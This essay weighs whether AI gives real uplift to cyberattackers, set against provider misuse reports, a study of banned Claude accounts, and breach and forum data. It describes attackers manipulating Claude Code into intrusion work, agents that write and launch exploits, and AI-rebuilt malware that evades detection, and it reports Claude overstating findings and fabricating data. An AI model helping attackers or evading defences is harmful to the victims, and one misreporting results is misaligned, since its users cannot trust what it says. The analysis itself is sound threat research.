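Anthropic introduces the case by claiming that AI is turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced persistent threats, a term for government-backed hacking groups. But it doesn't describe this person's training, work history or anything they did before they had AI. It seems to call them "low-level" because they worked alone for a political cause, which some very good programmers also do. The hacktivist was already skilled if they spotted the WordPress flaw and had Claude help turn it into an exploit, but may not have been if they asked Claude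 for a way in and followed its instructions. Anthropic doesn't say who found the flaw, so the hacktivist's skill without AI is unknown.

### Students with some security training

The Chinese-speaking espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 falls between the unskilled and the expert. One of its two computing undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, which suggests real ability, though probably less than a veteran's.

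The rest of the group may have been more experienced. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) credits "two Chinese undergraduates" with running the operation's search for software flaws. Anthropic writes only that two of the operators were students and does not give the others' backgrounds. A reader of the news story could easily conclude that two students alone had matched a state hacking unit.

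The group targeted about fifty organisations. It stole student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also had AI agents look for flaws in security products and network devices around the clock, including while the operators were away. One of these searches produced "more than a dozen possible zero day findings in a single month". A zero-day is a flaw that the product's maker doesn't yet know about.

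The monthly figure counts possible flaws, some of which may be harmless, already public or imaginary. Anthropic does not say how many of that month's findings held up. Elsewhere it reports that the group confirmed in its own laboratory several previously unknown flaws in a security product, and produced working exploits for several families of network devices, so the programme did find some real flaws.

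Attackers like these might gain the most from AI. The operators knew enough to set up a test laboratory and check what the model found, but a small group could hardly have examined so much software by hand. A large expert team would have needed the help less, and the firewall attacker could not have told good findings from bad. This is only one case, though, and what the group could have done without AI is a guess.

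### Two campaigns linked to governments

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. *AI as Cyberattacker* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the company as saying that it detected the campaign that September and has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into roughly thirty targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attempts succeeded in "a small number of cases".

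If the attribution to a state group is right, the attackers probably had skill and resources of their own. Even so, they had a lower success rate than the lone hacktivist, breaching only a few of their thirty targets while the hacktivist breached a third. But the state group's targets included banks and government agencies, which are usually much harder to breach than the small political organisations' websites that the hacktivist attacked.

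heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Code carried out "80 to 90 percent" of the intrusion work by itself. Several outside experts doubted this. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some researchers accused the company of overstating the incident or making it up. A critic quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that little of the report could be checked, because it did not say which tools the attackers had used, what they had taken or who was at risk. Without such details, other security teams can't look for traces of the campaign in their own networks. The missing details are a good reason to be cautious about the 80 to 90% figure, but they are not evidence that the campaign never happened.

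Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work would not measure uplift, because it leaves out the time people spend checking the results. In a passage of its report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the attackers had to check its results carefully. Suppose an operation would take people 100 hours, and AI does 90 hours of that work but creates 30 hours of checking. The people still work 40 hours, so they save 60% of their time rather than 90%. A beginner would need longer to check the same results, or would miss the errors, so unreliable results reduce the benefit of AI most for unskilled attackers.

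The Russian espionage actor in Anthropic's 2026 report, GTG-20006, is probably the most skilled attacker of the five. Anthropic linked the actor to Russian state espionage from its methods and targets. CyberScoop repeats the connection to Midnight Blizzard but relies on the same report, so it adds no independent support. Anthropic notes that in July 2026 Microsoft published an account of one of the actor's methods, an attack on hotel Wi-Fi. That account helps confirm the activity, but Anthropic doesn't cite it as evidence of who was responsible.

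This actor had automated much of its operation, and Anthropic found that the human operator stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. AI helped the actor steal and organise hundreds of gigabytes of data, including email from at least eight organisations. AI agents also rebuilt the actor's malware whenever security products detected it. Detection used to slow attackers down by forcing them to make new tools. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now rebuild their tools faster than defenders can detect them, "at least in theory". For a group that could already make malware, AI would mainly save time and labour.

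The firewall attacker and the Russian actor both had AI and both ran into defences. The firewall attacker gave up and looked for someone easier to attack, while the Russian actor had prepared a system for getting past them. The actor-limited explanation predicts a difference like this, but the two attackers also differed in their models, targets and resources, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from skill.

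### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic concludes from its 2026 cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". CyberScoop opened its story with much the same claim, that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. A case would support this claim only if the attack was sophisticated and the attacker demonstrably lacked the skill to carry it out alone.

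| Attacker | Skill apart from AI, and who judged it | Model | What AI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall attacker | Low to medium: AWS, from the attacker's own files | At least two commercial services | Tools and attack plans, which mostly failed at well-defended targets |
| Lone hacktivist | Unclear: Anthropic implies it was low but gives no history | Claude | An exploit, custom tools and a search platform |
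| Group with two students | Partly known: Anthropic, from two members' education and work | Claude | A continuous search for software flaws |
| Campaign of November 2025 | Probably high: Anthropic, from its attribution to a state | Claude Code | Most of the intrusion work, by Anthropic's estimate |
| Russian espionage actor | Probably high: Anthropic, from methods and targets | Claude | Automated malware repair, phishing and data handling |

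None of the five cases clearly shows an unskilled attacker using AI to carry out a sophisticated attack. The firewall attacker lacked skill, but the attack was simple and spread over many victims. The hacktivist's attack was more sophisticated, but nobody has shown that the hacktivist lacked skill. The students come closest, although at least one of them had professional training and they may not have led the work.

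The 2026 cases better support a narrower claim, which Anthropic also makes, that AI has closed a gap in "labor and tooling". One person can now do work that used to take a team, but that person may still need to be good at hacking. The hacktivist may have replaced several colleagues with AI and still relied on their own judgement at every difficult point. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) similarly reported in April that a person, rather than fully autonomous AI, was typically still behind these attacks. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that AI's main contribution so far is efficiency.

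A single well-documented case, however unusual, would be enough to prove the bold claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. For this claim, it therefore matters less that Anthropic chose its most notable cases. But none of them includes good enough evidence that the attacker lacked skill.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem for another of the report's statements, that defenders should assume these capabilities are available to "any actors who are motivated to use them". Suppose 1,000 unskilled hacktivists tried to run a campaign like the one against the political parties. Anthropic could publish the same striking case whether 500 of them succeeded or only one did. Readers would need to know about the failures to tell which had happened, and a report on notable cases leaves most failures out. One such failure, reported by another source, is the firewall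 attacker, who was motivated and had several weeks with commercial AI tools but still could not get far against well-defended systems. Anthropic's statement may be prudent as a warning to defenders, but it is not an established fact about what most attackers can do.

### The objection from state-linked groups

The state-linked groups that providers caught in 2024 and 2025 are the hardest cases for the actor-limited explanation, because most of them seem to have gained little from the models, just as amateurs did. If providers had caught only amateurs, modest misuse would be weak evidence about the models.

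When OpenAI announced its first five cases in February 2024, it said state-affiliated groups may have advanced technology, large budgets and skilled staff. Yet the Russian group Forest Blizzard used ChatGPT mainly to look up satellite communications and radar imaging, and to get help with scripts. Microsoft, which worked on the same cases, saw attackers treating AI as "another productivity tool".

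A year later, Google reported larger numbers in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), its review of how threat actors had used Gemini. It identified government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries, including over ten Iranian groups. The groups mostly used Gemini to research targets and known flaws, fix code, and write or translate text. Google compared the benefit for skilled attackers to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two established hacking toolkits, and judged that the language models of the time were unlikely on their own to enable breakthroughs.

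How much this should count against the actor-limited explanation depends on what else could make a state-linked group's AI use look modest. Suppose a reader thinks the models were equally likely to offer skilled attackers a little or a lot. Every group's use would look modest if the models offered a little, but even if they offered a lot, a group's use could look modest because it lacked skill or did its important work elsewhere. The table shows what the reader should believe after seeing five modest cases, as in February 2024.

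| Chance that a group looks modest even if the models offer skilled attackers a lot | Chance that all five groups look modest | Belief that the models offered a little |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 75% | 24% | 81% |
| 95% | 77% | 56% |

The calculation assumes that each group's behaviour is independent of the others', which may be wrong. If there is a 50% chance that all competent groups keep their serious work away from American AI companies, every group could look modest for the same reason. The reader's belief could then never rise above 67%, however many such groups the providers caught.

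#### Were these groups highly skilled?

State-sponsored attackers aren't always skilled. In November 2025, Google described an Iranian state-sponsored group, TEMP.Zagros, that had relied on public hacking tools and was beginning to develop its own. The group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Those details helped Google disrupt the whole campaign. An attacker can also be skilled in some areas and not others. A suspected Chinese group could run an intrusion on Windows systems but asked Gemini for help with cloud systems it did not know well.

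The groups of 2024 may also have been good at hacking and bad at using AI. Google saw them make only basic attempts to get round Gemini's safeguards. One government-backed group pasted in a publicly available prompt, asked for code to overwhelm a website with traffic, and abandoned the session when Gemini refused. Weak AI skills would fit the actor-limited explanation, which covers how much attackers could get out of the models as well as how well they could hack.

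But this reply can't explain every case. Forest Blizzard is Microsoft's name for APT28, a Russian military intelligence group with a long record of serious intrusions. At least some of the other groups, which came from more than 20 countries, very likely had the skill to do more too.

#### Did they keep their serious work elsewhere?

A spy agency has good reason to keep its most sophisticated work off an American company's model, since the company can read what its users enter. Google observed only limited use of Gemini by Russian government-backed hackers, which could reflect such caution or a lack of interest. Nimmo and colleagues noted that threat actors also move between models, so a single provider may see only the routine parts of an operation.

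APT28 shows how this could happen. In June 2025, Google found the group using PROMPTSTEAL, malware that relied on a model neither Google nor OpenAI ran. This hidden use was more inventive than what OpenAI had seen in 2024. But the malware requested only simple commands, which APT28 could have written into it directly, so the model probably added little to what the group could already do.

Other state-linked groups were less cautious. The Iranian groups asked Google's model about topics ranging from potential targets to exploit code. The group behind the November 2025 campaign and the Russian espionage actor both ran large parts of their operations through Claude, where Anthropic could see them. Some state-linked groups will evidently accept the risk of monitoring if the help is good enough. The groups of 2024 may have brought only small tasks because the models did only small tasks well.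 We still can't tell what more careful groups were doing, since a group that avoided monitored services would not appear in either year's reports.

#### Did they need AI least?

A group with good hackers, its own tools and a large budget plausibly gains less from a model that can do some of what its staff already do. But this does not support the explanation that uplift was low because attackers lacked skill. If skilled groups gained little because the models could not do anything beyond the groups' existing abilities, then the models limited the uplift, and a more capable attacker would not have gained much either.

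It is still possible that people in the middle gain most, because they have enough skill to use the model well but not enough to do without it. The students in the Chinese-speaking group fit that description. A skilled state hacking unit can also be short of time. The Russian actor didn't need AI to teach it how to build malware, but rebuilding the malware after every detection takes hours that it could spend on other targets.

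#### What remains of the objection

The objection is strongest for 2024. The replies weaken it, but the best hacking groups in the reports got modest help from models that also did badly in most expert tests at the time. Weak models are the simpler explanation for both results. But Google's review covers only the Gemini web application, so it is poor evidence about what a skilled group could have achieved that year by building its own software around a model.

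By September 2025, it was no longer true that every state-linked group had gained little from AI. If Anthropic's account of the November 2025 campaign is even roughly right, a model did a large share of one group's intrusion work. Anthropic, as quoted by Schneier, attributes this to abilities that models had lacked a year earlier, or had only in a much less developed form. If so, the models' limits were an important reason why state-linked groups achieved so little with AI in 2024. Those limits would not explain why the firewall attacker, who had commercial AI tools in early 2026, still got stuck where a better hacker might have kept going.

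## Does the change in the reports between 2025 and 2026 settle the question?

The reports became more alarming as the models improved, which we would expect if weak models had kept misuse modest in 2024 and 2025. This doesn't settle the question, because the reports would also have become more alarming if more skilled attackers had started using AI, if attackers had acquired better software for running the models, or if providers had got better at finding serious misuse.

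The largest dataset on the change comes from a June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues of 832 banned Claude accounts, which covers March 2025 to March 2026. The share of accounts that scored at medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to about 56% in the second six. The researchers suggest that AI is helping attackers carry out increasingly sophisticated operations more easily.

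### How an account got into the study, and how it got its score

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The 832 are only some of the accounts it investigated and banned that year. The researchers chose them because they had enough detail to match each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the techniques attackers use. This probably over-represents people who used Claude heavily, since somebody who asked two vague questions would leave little to match.

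The table shows what raises each part of an account's score out of 100.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical sophistication, matches with threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model able to enable the requested harm, and an interface that can automate actions |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators |

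Two accounts can get the same total score for different reasons. Suppose a state hacker with obvious intent gets almost nothing useful from Claude and scores 35 + 5 + 10, while a beginner with no clear purpose gets working malware and scores 5 + 30 + 15. Both total 50, although the beginner gained far more. Because the score has no baseline, higher scores don't show that uplift has increased.

### What the rise from 33% to 56% measures

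A fairly small change in scores can move many accounts over a threshold. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding about six points to every account's score would raise the share at medium risk or higher from 33% to 56%. The standard deviation is invented, but the average score in the study was 46.8, so many accounts may have been near the middle of the scale.

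Scores could also rise because Claude improved. The vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do, so the same request from the same attacker could presumably score higher with a newer model. The increase would reflect a real gain in what Claude could offer, but not how much of it the attacker used. A move to agentic tools such as Claude Code would also raise scores, but that probably mattered less, because the researchers found no statistically significant difference in risk between people who used different interfaces.

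The attackers' requests changed much less than their scores did. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Requests for help finding user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and requests for help with automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while requests for help developing attack tools fell by 12%. These figures suggest a small shift from preparing attacks towards working inside victims' networks. They may be better evidence of a change in behaviour than the scores, because they don't depend on how the researchers awarded points. But only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network.

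Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in scores. It could also have contributed to the increase they report in attackers asking for help inside networks, because a provider that gets better at spotting such requests will ban more of the people who make them. They treat that increase as separate evidence of a real change.

### Why the weak link with skill is hard to interpret

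The researchers also conclude that the population of attackers is moving towards riskier activities "without requiring the actors themselves to become any more skilled". They give skill so little weight partly because its correlation with the rest of the score is only 0.28.

That correlation may be low partly because the study includes only misusers who got caught. Height matters a lot in basketball, but it is a poor guide to who plays best among professionals because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, a sample with few highly skilled attackers can make skill look less important than it is. If skill had a correlation of 0.5 with the rest of the score among all misusers, and the caught accounts had only half the spread in skill, the correlation among the caught accounts would be about 0.28.

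This calculation assumes a straight-line relationship and a provider that selects on skill alone, so 0.5 isn't an estimate of the true figure. Random errors in Claude's skill grades would also weaken the correlation. Even a perfectly measured correlation would be about the score rather than uplift.

### Could a change in who got caught explain the rise?

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher could have risen without any attacker getting more from AI, if the second half of the year simply contained more skilled people. Suppose that 28% of weak attackers and 78% of strong ones score medium or higher, and that these rates never change. If *s* is the share of accounts that belong to strong attackers:

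Share at medium or higher = 0.28 × (1 − s) + 0.78 × s = 0.28 + 0.50 × s

A total of 33% requires *s* to be 10%, and a total of 56% requires *s* to be 56%. So strong attackers would have to grow from a tenth of the accounts to more than half within a year. That would be remarkable, though not impossible in a sample that depends on which attackers Anthropic catches and selects.

The required change depends on how differently weak and strong attackers score.

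| Gap between strong and weak attackers' rates | Rise needed in the strong share |
|---|---|
| 80 points | 29 points |
| 50 points | 46 points |
| 30 points | 77 points |
| Under 23 points | Impossible |

The study found a correlation of only 0.28, which suggests that the real gap is below 50 points. In the invented example, the correlation between being strong and scoring medium or higher would be about 0.47 if both halves of the year had the same number of accounts. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the researchers used finer grades of skill and removed skill from the score. The narrow range of skill among caught attackers doesn't weaken the comparison, since the example also covers only caught attackers. So a change in who got caught probably doesn't explain the whole rise, unless the skill grades are very inaccurate.

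A larger share of strong attackers could still explain part of the rise. If that share had grown from 10% to 30%, the total share of accounts scoring medium or higher would have reached 43%, which accounts for 10 of the 23 points. But the mix of attackers might not have changed at all. With strong attackers still a tenth of the accounts, the total would also reach 56% if 53% of weak attackers and 80% of strong ones now scored medium or higher.

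Anthropic could test this by publishing, for each half of the year, how many accounts had each skill grade and what share of each grade scored medium or higher. But if Claude graded beginners with good AI agents as experts, an improvement in the model would look like an influx of skilled attackers.

### What Google found in 2026

Google doesn't score accounts, but its reports describe a similar change. In May 2026, Google announced that it had found, for the first time, a zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Prominent criminals had planned to use it widely against a popular system administration tool. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, but the attacker still needed a valid login. Google may have prevented the attack by finding the exploit first.

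Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so it had no chats to read. It was highly confident that they had used some AI model because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity rating. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google argues that models are good at noticing this kind of flaw, a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. But the attackers were prominent criminals, and they might have managed without AI.

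According to the same report, attackers still used AI mostly for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do, and Google had seen no breakthrough in influence operations. The change from 2025 was therefore mainly in hacking.

Google published its next report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, on 8 September. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from that spring in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up AI agents there. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and some instructions for the agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed errors and changed internet addresses without human help.

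In September, Google still described the overall trend as "a gradual maturation of tradecraft" and said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. SecurityBrief Asia reports this caveat more narrowly, as applying to autonomous pipelines for zero-day exploits. That version is easier to reconcile with the six-hour campaign.

Ten weeks later, Google published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that Google had found an exposed server running a system named exploit_agent. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security fix, works out what the fix repaired, then writes and launches an exploit. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without a person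 involved. In May, it had only seen AI assist with those steps, one of its analysts told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*).

### Better models

The models clearly improved between the early reports and the later ones. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 around the time the second half of its study began, and by AISI's estimates, the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every few months. By October 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) had shown that a freely downloadable model could attack recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 of computing. The model did this by studying published fixes, as exploit_agent does with web applications.

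If better models caused the shift, then older models were one of the things holding attackers back. This supports the model-limited explanation, but by less than it may seem. Here is an invented example, with uplift measured in extra breaches per year:

| | Model from 2025 | Model from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attacker | 1 | 10 |
| Strong attacker | Unknown | Unknown |

At best, comparing weak attackers over time shows how much they gained from the 2025 and 2026 models. To tell the two explanations apart, we also need to know how much a strong attacker would have gained from the 2025 model. Suppose a weak attacker gained one breach from the 2025 model and ten from the 2026 model. If a strong attacker would have gained two breaches from the 2025 model, the model was the main limit that year, and if 40, the weak attacker's own skill was. The increase from one to ten fits either case, because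 a better model can make up for skills that the attacker lacks.

### The spread of scaffolding

Attackers also gained access to better scaffolding. In May 2026, Google described a suspected Chinese group using two agentic hacking tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. By November, several criminal groups and suspected Chinese espionage groups were using publicly available agentic hacking tools. The FBI warned that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, healthcare, energy and other sectors.

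Software like this lets people who could not have built it benefit from its makers' expertise. If it would have worked well with 2025 models, those models could already have done more for attackers, and the earlier cases were modest because most attackers lacked the tools. That would support the actor-limited explanation. GTG-1002, the group behind the November 2025 campaign, had built its own scaffolding by September 2025, so at least one attacker was already getting more out of the models than most.

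But some of the newer tools may depend on newer models. An agent that loses track of its task after ten steps won't be much use in a system that requires fifty. Attackers started using better models and better scaffolding in the same months, so the reports can't show how much each contributed.

Money may have mattered too. Google considers the cost of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security. Some attackers avoid the cost by stealing access, and in some 2026 cases the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. An attacker who could not afford a good model in 2025 was limited by their own resources, even if they were an excellent hacker.

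### Different attackers

By September 2026, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, was telling defenders to assume that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to Cybersecurity Dive. If that is even roughly true, AI's users now include skilled attackers who used to work without it.

The arrival of skilled attackers would mean that the cases of 2024 and 2025 were modest partly because of who was using AI, as the actor-limited explanation holds. It would not show that these attackers gained much from AI. They were already breaking into valuable targets, and if they keep doing so while using a chatbot, the reports will contain more serious attacks even if the chatbot contributes nothing.

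Skilled attackers may also have started using AI because the models had become good enough to be worth the effort. In that case, their absence from the earlier reports would be evidence that the models of 2024 and 2025 were of little use to them. So whether a change in who uses AI favours the actor-limited explanation depends on why the skilled attackers waited.

### Changes in detection and publication

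Changes in detection alone could explain the shift in Anthropic's data if Anthropic had become about 2.6 times as good at catching riskier accounts as low-risk ones. Suppose it caught 20% of both kinds in the first half of the year, and 33% of the accounts it caught were at medium risk or higher. If it then caught 52% of the riskier accounts and still 20% of the others, the riskier share would rise to 56% without any change among attackers. That would be a large improvement for six months, so detection alone seems an unlikely cause, but Anthropic has not published the detection rates needed to rule it out.

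Some of the difference between Google's earlier and later conclusions may come from its wider range of sources. Its January 2025 review covered only the Gemini web application. The September 2026 report also draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and on activity in cybercrime communities, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). One of its cases is a Chinese-linked group that attacked US medical facilities and ran its own model on cloud systems it had broken into, as ITPro reports. Google could not have found this activity by reading Gemini chats.

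The tools may also have made attackers easier to find. Google observed that agentic hacking frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders catch them. If so, their users will make up a larger share of the reports than of all attackers. The evidence for exploit_agent came from a server that its operator had failed to secure. If the operator had secured it, Google might still be reporting that it had seen no fully autonomous attacks. Similar systems may have been running unnoticed when Google said this in September.

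Reports on notable attacks mostly leave out exploits that don't work, which can make progress look even greater. Help Net Security reports that hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online after developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026. It also describes a wider flood of such failures written by AI.

Figures from outside the misuse reports are less affected by these problems. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. A change in how AI companies ban accounts can't explain that increase. But the August figure covers only one month, and it doesn't show how many of the exploits involved AI or how skilled the attackers were.

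If changes in detection and publication caused most of the shift in the reports, the shift would be weak evidence for either explanation. Serious misuse could already have been happening in 2025 without appearing in the reports, which would make the modest cases that did appear a poorer guide to misuse as a whole. Later comparisons will have the same problem, because Anthropic updated Claude's classifiers to detect the highest-risk attackers after it studied the 832 accounts. Its future reports may therefore contain more of these attackers even if their behavior doesn't change.

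## When are mundane cases good evidence of low uplift?

Sceptics about uplift can also use evidence from victims, not just the cases that AI companies catch. If AI had made skilled attackers far more productive, their victims would probably have noticed. Companies would have lost more data, insurers would have paid more claims, and incident responders, the specialists victims call after a break-in, would have had more work. In the earlier two-worlds example, the provider missed 98 of the 100 strong attackers, but those attackers would still have caused 4,900 extra breaches.

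A lack of evidence for large uplift is evidence against it when such evidence would probably have turned up by now. Suppose a reader thinks large and small uplift are equally likely, and that small uplift would leave no trace in victims' records. If large uplift had a 95% chance of showing in those records by now, finding no trace should raise the reader's belief in small uplift from 50% to about 95%. If that chance were only 10%, the belief should rise to just 53%.

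The sceptical argument is therefore strongest when somebody can see the harm, enough time has passed for it to come to light, and people can distinguish it from the harm that ordinary attacks cause.

### What a large effect would leave behind

Ransomware is easy to see because criminals who lock a company's files have to contact it to get paid. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), a summary of investigations by Google's incident-response business, reports that in 44% of ransomware cases the attackers told the victim about the break-in.

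Spies try to stay undetected. The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for 122 days, and intrusions that used a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Organisations typically keep logs for only 90 days, and some intruders delete them sooner, so investigators may never learn how an attack began.

These delays limit what a report on 2025 can show. A BRICKSTORM intrusion of average length discovered on the last day of 2025 would have begun in early December 2024, when the attacker had only 2024 models. Based on the median delay, more than half of the spies who broke in after August 2025 would still have been undetected at the end of the year.

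AI-assisted attacks are also hard to tell from ordinary ones. Investigators can find AI when an attacker builds it into malware. Mandiant found one program, QUIETVAULT, that looked for AI tools on infected machines and used them to search for configuration files. But an email written by a model looks much like any other. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, Gambit Security obtained one attacker's instructions to Claude Code only after getting into the attacker's private servers.

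Sceptics can partly avoid this problem by counting all attacks. If AI had doubled the number of break-ins, the increase would appear in the total even if nobody knew which ones involved AI. But the total can stay flat despite real uplift. Suppose AI lets attackers attempt 50% more break-ins, while better defences stop a third of those that would once have succeeded. The number of successful break-ins stays the same (1.5 × 2/3 = 1), but without AI it would have fallen by a third.

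The total number of attacks can also hide gains that go to only a few people. If 2% of attackers doubled their output and the rest gained nothing, the total would rise by about 2%, which nobody would notice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that it is hard to attribute trends to AI. This is a problem both for people who blame AI for a year with many attacks and for sceptics who treat a year with few as proof that AI is weak.

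### Incident response and breach statistics

Mandiant's staff spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that the company does not consider 2025 the year "where breaches were the direct result of AI". He attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures.

Mandiant's cases are probably the best evidence the sceptics have, because they include the spies and organised criminals whom AI providers are likely to miss. Victims discovered 52% of the intrusions themselves, outsiders reported 34%, and attackers announced the other 14%. Nobody had to read an attacker's chats to find these cases. But Mandiant's owner sells AI models, so it has an interest in the answer.

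Whether an attack was "the direct result of AI" is also a demanding test. A victim's mistake explains why an attack worked, but not how the attacker became able to attempt it. For example, the attacker who got into 600 firewalls in early 2026 exploited weak passwords, but also used AI throughout.

Mandiant's figures on phishing support the sceptics more directly. According to CSIS, Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing emails as on traditional ones. If that advantage had carried over to break-ins, email should have started a growing share of them, but its share fell from 14% in 2024 to 6% in 2025. Kutscher thinks automated defences had improved and attackers had switched to phone calls, which started 11% of break-ins. The number of email break-ins could still have risen if total break-ins had grown more than 2.3-fold, but there is no sign in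 these figures that better emails transformed the whole attack.

Another figure shows how easily people could credit AI with an unrelated change. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then hand access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. The median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes the drop to closer cooperation, as the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original break-in.

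The telecoms company Verizon publishes a larger annual survey. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents and 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Verizon judged that AI's main impact was "currently operational", meaning it automated and scaled up techniques defenders already knew how to detect. News Times' *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says* (2026) adds that Verizon thought this judgement might already be out of date.

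Verizon's judgement probably isn't independent support for what AI companies had found. The blog post *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst* (2026) explains that Verizon's AI section analyses 793 threat actors whom Anthropic had sanctioned for misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic confirms that Verizon's report includes some results from its own study of 832 banned accounts. Treating the two publications as separate evidence would therefore probably count many of the same people twice.

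Verizon's breach counts cover far more than Anthropic's users, but they don't show which attackers used AI. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reported that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, ahead of stolen passwords for the first time. Verizon mentioned in the same line that AI was speeding up attacks. ThaiCERT combined the two claims in a headline about AI-assisted attacks "in 31% of recent data breaches", but the 31% includes every breach that began with a flaw, whether or not AI was involved. Flaws have been the most common way in among Mandiant's cases for six years running, since before ChatGPT existed, so AI is a doubtful explanation for their lead in Verizon's data.

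News Times also reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025. A figure like this can rise without any uplift. Suppose 100 groups each carry out ten attacks a year, and the number of groups that use AI grows from 20 to 38. Attacks by AI-enabled groups will rise by 90%, from 200 to 380, while total attacks stay at 1,000.

### What criminals tell each other

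Researchers can also look for uplift on the forums where criminals trade tools and advice. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, collected 97,895 threads from a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre database of more than 100 million posts. The threads used AI-related terms and started between November 2022 and December 2025. The researchers used software to sort them by topic and analysed about 3,200 closely. One author read more than 20,000 further discussions.

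Hughes and colleagues found no evidence that AI had caused major structural disruption to cybercrime. Forum members complained that chatbots sold for crime did not produce usable code without expert help. Coding assistants mostly saved time for people who could already program, while beginners found ready-made attack scripts more useful.

The researchers give good reasons for taking this silence seriously. They argue that real gains would have left "far more evidence" because AI was fashionable, sellers would have advertised tools that worked, and anyone who could show a reliable method would have gained status. The forums did contain such evidence where AI was useful. For example, members openly shared ways to fill websites with AI-written text for advertising money. This makes the lack of success stories about AI-written malware more informative.

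Hughes and colleagues also found that discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which they think may mean that the methods had started to work. This complicates the argument, because if people stop discussing a method once they have mastered it, a quiet forum can be a sign of success. With malware, though, they found no earlier run of success stories.

Anyone can join the forums in this study, so it misses invitation-only groups and larger criminal organisations. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, included some forums that vet their members. They searched for discussions of malicious AI use between January and July 2025 and kept 163 threads from 21 forums. They rated 32% of the conversations as technically expert, but concluded that criminals' use of AI was at the "experimental curiosity stage".

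Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves. A beginner can gain status by sharing a trick, but an expert with a profitable method has more to lose if competitors or the police learn about it. A lack of success stories from experts is therefore weaker evidence of low uplift than a lack of them from beginners.

Both studies end before the 2026 cases. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a June review by the security company Rapid7, still described AI as a "productivity layer" for routine criminal work and found that attackers had not adopted autonomous hacking systems the way people had expected.

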